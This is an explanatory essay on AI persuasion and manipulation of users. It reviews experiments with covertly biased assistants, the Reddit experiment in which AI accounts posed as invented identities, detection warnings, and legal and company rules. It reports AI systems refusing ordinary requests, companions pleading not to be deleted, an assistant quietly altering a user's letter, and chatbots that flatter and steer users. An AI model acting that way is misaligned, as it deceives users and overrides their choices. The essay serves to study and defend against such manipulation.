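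The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of their system. One used only the text of the post. Another also used a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The third used a model trained on successful past comments. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and picked one, which a researcher checked for harmful content.

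The first two versions earned deltas for 17% and 18% of their comments and the third for 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. Many human commenters may not have tried very hard, but the first two versions also did better than about 96% of the community's most experienced persuaders.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 from the analysis because the posts later disappeared. If the three groups were similar in size and none of the missing comments had earned a delta, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. That is still higher than the human rate, but the researchers did not randomly assign human and AI commenters to posts.

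According to the researchers, no user raised concerns at the time that AI had written the comments, though some may have been suspicious and said nothing. Posters who awarded deltas had asked for counterarguments and publicly credited the ones that persuaded them, so they noticed and accepted the influence but missed its source. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Any poster who gave weight to such a story accepted the argument partly on false grounds.

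The outcry began on 26 April 2025, when the community's moderators revealed the experiment. Their announcement drew about 1,500 comments, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the AI comments, the community reacted mainly to the identities the accounts had claimed.

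This anger was about deception and the lack of consent. It does not show that anyone felt pressured by the comments when they first read them, or whether people went back to their old opinions. To find out, researchers could have asked the posters who had awarded deltas whether they wanted to take them back.

The disclosure may have affected trust more broadly. One Retraction Watch reader wrote that they "would become unpersuadable" if such accounts became common. That reader would then resist persuasion from everyone in that setting, including honest human commenters.

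### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Product audits and public complaints lack a comparison group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, combined random assignment with fairly ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built assistant that could search the web, write code and talk aloud. After four weeks, some participants' assistants received secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

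After eight weeks, this had shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Some participants with an unmodified assistant then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. They could easily tell what it was doing, and rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than other participants rated a chatbot that talked about autumn.

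The influence that people noticed was about ten times as strong as the influence the researchers tried to hide. Openness doesn't necessarily explain the difference, because the open conversation was entirely about basic income and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. The secretly biased assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in that group never encountered the subject. But lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect on those whom the assistant's arguments reached was still only 0.068.

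Users of the biased assistant rated it slightly higher on trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and on being biased, by 0.12 points. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages can't show how many people noticed, because a few strong suspicions could produce the same average as many weak ones.

The groups did not differ detectably in their trust in the assistant or in the number of messages they sent. But Velez and colleagues paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which could have hidden a drop in use. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. The experiment did not measure anger or whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, so the reluctance to continue could reflect reactance or just a preference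 for a less biased assistant.

### What people expect to notice

People asked about influence in general terms expect friendly tactics to be the hardest to detect. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine a person trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as hand over money or work for free. Participants rated 40 techniques on seven-point scales. In the table, higher scores mean that participants judged a technique to be more hidden, more restrictive of choice, more effective or more harmful.

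| Technique | Covertness | Lack of choice | Effectiveness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being friendly and helpful | 5.06 | 2.94 | 4.23 | 2.11 |
| Humour | 4.75 | 2.72 | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Compliments, praise or flattery | 4.13 | 2.65 | 3.08 | 2.39 |
| Logical reasons | 3.54 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 2.27 |
| Causing guilt | 3.13 | 3.69 | 3.16 | 4.56 |
| Threats | 1.71 | 4.31 | 2.70 | 6.17 |

Of the 40 techniques, friendliness and helpfulness scored highest for both covertness and effectiveness, and lowest for harm. An assistant is supposed to be friendly and helpful, so users have little reason to treat these qualities as a warning. But participants rated a person, not an AI system. They were also predicting what they would notice, and people may be poor judges of that.

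Muir and colleagues also measured trait reactance with a version of Hong's scale. The most reactant tenth of participants rated the techniques as more hidden, more effective and more harmful than the least reactant tenth did. Muir and colleagues had expected more reactant people to find the techniques more obvious and less effective. Perhaps people who dislike influence suspect that they miss a lot of it. The result needs replication, because the comparison involves only 21 people at one extreme and 16 at the other, and the analysis treats each person's many ratings as if they came from different people.

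In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 34 people aged 18 to 29 compare actual chatbot replies, some manipulative and some neutral, in 11 scenarios drawn from real incidents. Participants readily noticed replies that faked professional authority, promoted a product or pried into private matters. They often missed politeness, flattery and unnecessary length, or took them for ordinary help.

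Most participants resisted replies that they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some replies they recognized as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. These interviews help explain how people interpret a reply, but the sample is too small and too young to show how common each reaction is. Participants could also compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which users of a real assistant can't normally do. Many were studying computing or design, so other users might miss more of the manipulation.

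Public complaints come from people's everyday use of their own assistants, but they include only what someone noticed and cared enough to post. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collected 118 public reports, many about assistants that used earlier conversations as a reason to resist a request. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts, and it accused the user of procrastinating. Other users described companion characters that begged not to be deleted.

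Yang then compared open and hidden interference in an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant openly resisted an instruction, fewer people completed the task, but any letters they sent still said what they had asked for. When it quietly wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% sent the letter. Some may have read it and decided suspension was better, but 11 of them said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. People in their position would have had no reason to complain online until they discovered the change.

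## Designing assistants that respect user autonomy

Changing "You must not eat the burger" to "Have you thought about a salad?" will probably lower users' reactance. If the advice is sound and users want it, the change removes needless irritation. But if a salad chain pays for the suggestion, the irritation was useful because it might have led users to ask why the assistant was giving that advice. The reactance score could fall by the same amount in both cases.

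Low reactance is therefore a poor design goal by itself. A company that only tried to minimise complaints could still use farewell hints like the companion chatbot's, which kept people talking without putting them off. Designers have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before choosing how politely to deliver them.

### Three tests of manipulation

Philosophers often distinguish manipulation from persuasion by how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion as able to work through reasons a person consciously evaluates. Manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions, or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get around that evaluation. This suggests a reasons test, which an assistant passes if it changes the user's mind by pointing to something that bears on the choice. For example, "The fries contain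 a lot of salt" passes, but "I'd be so disappointed in you" does not.

One objection is that all advice carries some influence of the wrong kind, because every list has an order and every sentence has a tone. Feelings can also be appropriate, since a user who is about to mix two dangerous medicines ought to be alarmed. The test can allow for this if it depends on whether the feeling fits the facts and whether the designer chose the order or tone to sway users. A list of hotels sorted by price passes, even though one hotel has to come first.

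A harder objection is that an assistant can mislead people with reasons alone if it leaves out the other side, as the flood-budget assistant did. Each of its arguments might pass the test individually, so the test must also cover whether the assistant would have selected the same arguments if it had no stake in the result.

The disclosure test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrowed a similar rule from the philosopher John Rawls: a government should adopt only policies it would be willing to defend in public. A designer can apply the test by imagining that the assistant explains its choices as it makes them. For example, most companies would be embarrassed if their assistant said, "I have described this hotel at greater length because it pays us."

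But users told about an influence may stick with their choice because they can't undo the effect on their thinking, as seems to have happened with the biased writing assistants. Others may reject good advice because the disclosure annoys them. It is better to ask users whether they approve of the method than whether they would change their choice. Users can approve of a method without noticing each time it is used, as a runner who hired a strict coach can approve of being pushed.

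The interest test is whether influence benefits the user or the company. A companion's plea to stay serves the app's usage figures, while a reminder about blood pressure serves the user. A benefit to the user can't excuse hidden influence, though. An assistant that secretly hid burger restaurants from a dieter might improve her health, but it would take the decision away from her. Open influence can also be acceptable when the company benefits, since a sponsored hotel may really be the best one available. The test is still useful for deciding which influence to examine most closely, because a company that earns money from one answer is a poor judge of whether it chose the reasons for that answer fairly. Users' interests should be defined by the aims they have stated, since a company can always claim to know what is good for them.

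An influence that fails any of these tests needs a specific defence, such as the user having asked for it.

### Telling users they are free to refuse

The easiest remedy is freedom-restoring wording, which tells listeners that the choice is still theirs. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, Guéguen and Pascual (2000) had helpers ask people for money. Telling people they were free to accept or refuse made them more likely to comply.

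Later research supports this. *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 52 studies with 28,759 participants, estimates an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51). If 30% of people would otherwise agree to a request, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 49%. The effect was stronger face to face, so a text chatbot would probably gain less from the technique.

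The phrase's success is awkward for designers who want to respect users' autonomy, because it helps get people to say yes while sounding like the opposite of pressure. A company could add it to every upsell and truthfully report that it reminds customers of their freedom.

How much this matters depends on why the phrase works. Carpenter and Pascual (2016), in *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations*, ran two studies to compare two explanations. The first is that the phrase removes a threat to people's freedom, so those who comply have only lost a reason to resist. The second is that people comply to return a courtesy, because refusing someone so polite feels rude. In that case, the phrase replaces one pressure with another.

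In another experiment, the word "liberty" printed on the requester's T-shirt also increased compliance, although a picture of the Statue of Liberty did not. A word on a T-shirt does little to make a request more polite, so this result counts against the politeness explanation. It also suggests that merely mentioning freedom can change what people do without informing them about their options.

An assistant should say "you are free to refuse" only when that is true in practice. If a user declines a salad and the assistant suggests it again at every meal, the statement is close to a lie. Designers can do more for users' freedom by making refusal easy, with a "no" button as visible as the "yes" button and no second request. Where the company profits from a yes, as with a subscription upgrade, there is a good case for showing only the two buttons, without the phrase.

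### Warnings during the conversation

Making influence easy to refuse doesn't help users who haven't noticed it. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings would help. They had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them, favouring one brand, claiming human memories or introducing a topic they hadn't raised.

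In some groups, an animated dog sat beside the chat. When a separate model detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups received a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Participants in every group could flag suspicious messages.

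| Help given | Steered decisions that followed the chatbot | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning, dismissable | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning, reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no help. The effect was clearest for a hotel that the chatbot praised although it cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people without help (15) chose it, compared with 13% (4) of those with the dismissable warning.

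The experiment doesn't show that dismissable warnings are the best of the four kinds of help. With 30 people per group, the gap of about 6 points between the dismissable warning and the briefings could easily be due to chance. The warning that required a typed reply may have annoyed people or led them to type anything to continue, but its result also did not differ significantly from the dismissable warning's.

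The compliance figures also overstate the chatbot's manipulative influence. They include people who accepted a sensible suggestion after a compliment, many of whom would have accepted it without the compliment. Every group used the same manipulative chatbot, so the number who would have accepted anyway is unknown.

False alarms are another concern. In the dismissable-warning group, the dog barked at an average of about four of the 18 messages in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. When two of the researchers read a sample of such messages, each found manipulation in only 2%, so nearly a third of the dog's barks were probably mistaken. People might start ignoring a dog like that, or start distrusting good advice, and measuring compliance with manipulative messages can't reveal that distrust.

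More surprisingly, people who had heard about a dozen warning barks from the dog reported no more awareness of manipulation afterwards than people who had no dog. They may have judged the warnings wrong or trivial, or the warnings may have made them check facts, such as the hotel's price, without changing their view of the chatbot.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that warnings can work. Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small label under each manipulative reply. They could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its aim.

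Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without these disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. Participants who saw the disclosures also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30). Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, even though the beliefs of those who saw the disclosures changed little.

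The warned participants seem to have resisted the chatbot with little anger. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages that these participants wrote. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said, 5% challenged its motives, and fewer than 1% were hostile. The survey didn't measure reactance, so some participants may have been annoyed without showing it, but most of the visible resistance was calm argument. This suggests that a product can help users resist influence without making them angry.

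These disclosures worked far better than the "Sponsored" labels on books, perhaps because they pointed to particular words and explained the motive behind them. The stakes also differed, because this chatbot's advice was harmful and the sponsored books were not. And people may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their minds just after reading that it is manipulative.

The main obstacle is accuracy. The interface identified the chatbot's tactics from the chatbot's own plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model agreed with human judges hardly better than chance, and the two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. An independent monitor would face the same problem with any manipulation subtler than the scripted kind. The company that runs an assistant can accurately report an instruction to favour a sponsor, but it has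 the least reason to do so.

### Teaching people how models work

Training users could protect them even when no warning appears. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which people act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the replies that human raters prefer, and they see how a model can learn to persuade. The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels, some of them marked "Featured".

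The training game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of untrained users were persuaded, about 37% of trained users would be. The estimate was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% to a 65% reduction. Participants also encountered the chatbot soon after the training, so the effect may not last.

It is also unclear whether the training made people more discerning or just harder to persuade. The share of people persuaded fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which the researchers regarded as ethical. Among those who paid, trained participants gave the charity more on average ($71.81, compared with $62.45) and the money-seeking chatbot less ($43.18, compared with $60.82). This pattern may reflect discernment, but the training may also have changed which people paid.

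In the hotel task, trained participants rated the chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did (6.17 vs. 5.31 out of 7), even though it was promoting particular hotels. Perhaps the chatbot seemed honest compared with the manipulative examples in the game. Teaching people to look for obvious manipulation could make them more comfortable with subtle manipulation.

### Removing the steering

Warnings and training leave the steering in place, so users have to defend themselves against it. Removing the steering spares them that effort. In the book-choice experiment, leaving out the assistant's instruction to persuade reduced sponsored choices far more than labels did.

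Deleting an instruction is not always enough, because steering can also enter through training, as it did when an update made ChatGPT flatter users. A company can look for unintended steering by swapping details that shouldn't matter. For example, it could ask the model to describe the same two hotels many times, swapping their names and order, and count the words and caveats in each description. If the descriptions change with the brand name rather than the facts, the model has a bias that the company should remove.

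Some users want to be steered. Someone training for a marathon may ask an assistant to be strict, and a neutral list of exercise options would not give them what they asked for. The user should control this setting and be able to switch it off. It should apply only to the goal they named, so permission to nag them about running should not extend to recommending running shoes.

### Legal and company rules

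Companies lose money when they remove profitable steering, so they may need rules to make them do it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to AI systems on the EU market since February 2025, bans "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

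The Act doesn't require proof that the company intended the harm, so it could apply to systems that learn manipulative behavior in training. But the harm condition excludes most of the influence in the experiments described so far. A chatbot that secretly persuades someone to choose a sponsored novel changes a decision without doing significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is also not in itself a harmful manipulative practice. The Act might cover a companion app that exploits a lonely user's guilt whenever they say goodbye, if a regulator could show the harm.

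Company rules reach further but are more weakly enforced. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, barred the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda. They counted selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as steering, a description that fits the book-selling models well. The February 2025 version also prohibited sycophancy, but OpenAI released the flattering update two months later, so a written rule evidently doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

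The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes close to the philosophers' tests. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict and customise it but may not direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for instance with false urgency. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one.

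Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It applies to the company's in-house MAI models and contains red lines that neither users nor business customers can override, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). One red line covers deception, including malicious deepfakes and attempts to evade human oversight. Models must also make their reasoning visible and stay within the goals they are given. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and intends the revised code to guide development from 2027.

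The red lines in Gibson's summary deal mainly with keeping AI under human control. An assistant could obey every authorised person, accept shutdown and still steer customers as its operator wants, for example by overselling a hotel to them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "harmful manipulation" among its capability thresholds, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but the framework deals with national security and large-scale threats to public safety.

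### Two messages rewritten

The table applies the tests and the evidence to two invented messages. One answers a user who says dinner is a burger, fries and a coke. The other involves two hotels like those in the watchdog experiment.

| Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "You must skip the burger! You've been doing so well, and I'd hate to see you throw it all away. Have a salad." | "That's a salty meal, and last week you asked me to help with your blood pressure. Leaving out the fries would cut some of the salt. If you'd rather have it all, I'll log it and leave it there." |
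| "Great taste! The Aurora is a boutique gem with a gorgeous lobby, and it's just your kind of place. The Beacon is also nearby." | "The Beacon fits your request better: $160 a night, rated 4.5. The Aurora is $210, rated 4.1, and has a larger lobby. The Aurora pays to advertise with us. That didn't affect this comparison." |

The rewritten health message leaves out "must" because the word makes people feel their freedom is threatened and did not increase acceptance in the thermostat study. It replaces the line about throwing it all away, which works through guilt, with a reason that bears on the meal, since reasons seem to do more than politeness to change people's plans. It also suggests a smaller change than giving up the burger.

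Mentioning last week's request shows that the goal is the user's own. It also puts some pressure on the user to stick to it, much as the foot-in-the-door technique does, so the assistant should make it easy to change the goal as well as the meal.

In the rewrite, the assistant tells the user what will happen if they refuse, instead of saying "you are free to refuse". This is more informative, and the company can check whether it is true. For example, the designer has broken a promise if the assistant brings up the fries again an hour later.

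The revised hotel message omits the compliment because the user's taste has no bearing on which hotel is better. It gives a price and a rating for both hotels, so a reader can see what the original left out. The recommendation is based on what the user asked for, assumed here to be good value. The message still mentions the Aurora's one real advantage, because an assistant that criticized sponsors to look honest would also be steering the user.

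Users see the disclosure before they choose, and it describes what the payment did and didn't buy. This is the least important change, given how little the labels on books achieved, and it is only acceptable if the disclosure is true. For it to be true, the company would have to generate the comparison without giving the model information about who pays. The Aurora would then be paying for a separate advertisement that looks like one, which will probably earn less than a friendly recommendation.

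### Measuring choice, reactance, detection and endorsement together

The hotel rewrite might still fail, so the company should test it. It could randomly assign users to the original message, the rewrite or a neutral assistant with no sponsor. It would need about 330 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35% in bookings of the sponsored hotel.

After the test measures choice, reactance and detection, researchers would tell users exactly what the assistant had done and ask whether they endorse it. Smith and colleagues provide a useful model for this step. Their participants rated the advice for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they planned to follow it, both before and after learning the chatbot's hidden aim. Ratings fell whether or not participants had seen warnings, but on three of the five questions they fell further among those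 who had not. The size of the drop is a rough measure of how much the assistant had kept from its users.

A question about the method should follow, such as "Would you want an assistant to advise you this way again?" The results in the table are invented.

| Measure | Neutral | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked the sponsored hotel | 25% | 50% | 27% |
| Freedom threat (1–7) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
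| Named the promoted hotel | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Would want this kind of advice again | 85% | 40% | 83% |

A company that measured only reactance would conclude that the original message was harmless. The other rows show that the message doubled bookings of the worse hotel, only about 12% of users noticed after correcting for lucky guesses in the neutral group, and most objected once they knew. The rewrite barely affects bookings, and most people who see it know who the sponsor is.

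Endorsement has a weakness, because people an assistant has thoroughly persuaded may approve of its methods. For example, users of flattering chatbots called them fair. The company should also describe each method to people who have never used the assistant and ask whether they would allow it. If users approve of a method that most outsiders would refuse, the influence may have caused their approval.

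Designers should interpret the same four measures differently for the health message. A rise in salad orders would not be a concern if users could say what the assistant was encouraging, felt free to order the burger and were glad of the reminder after learning how it worked. If orders rose just as much but few users had noticed any suggestion, designers should find out which part of the message caused the increase before releasing it.
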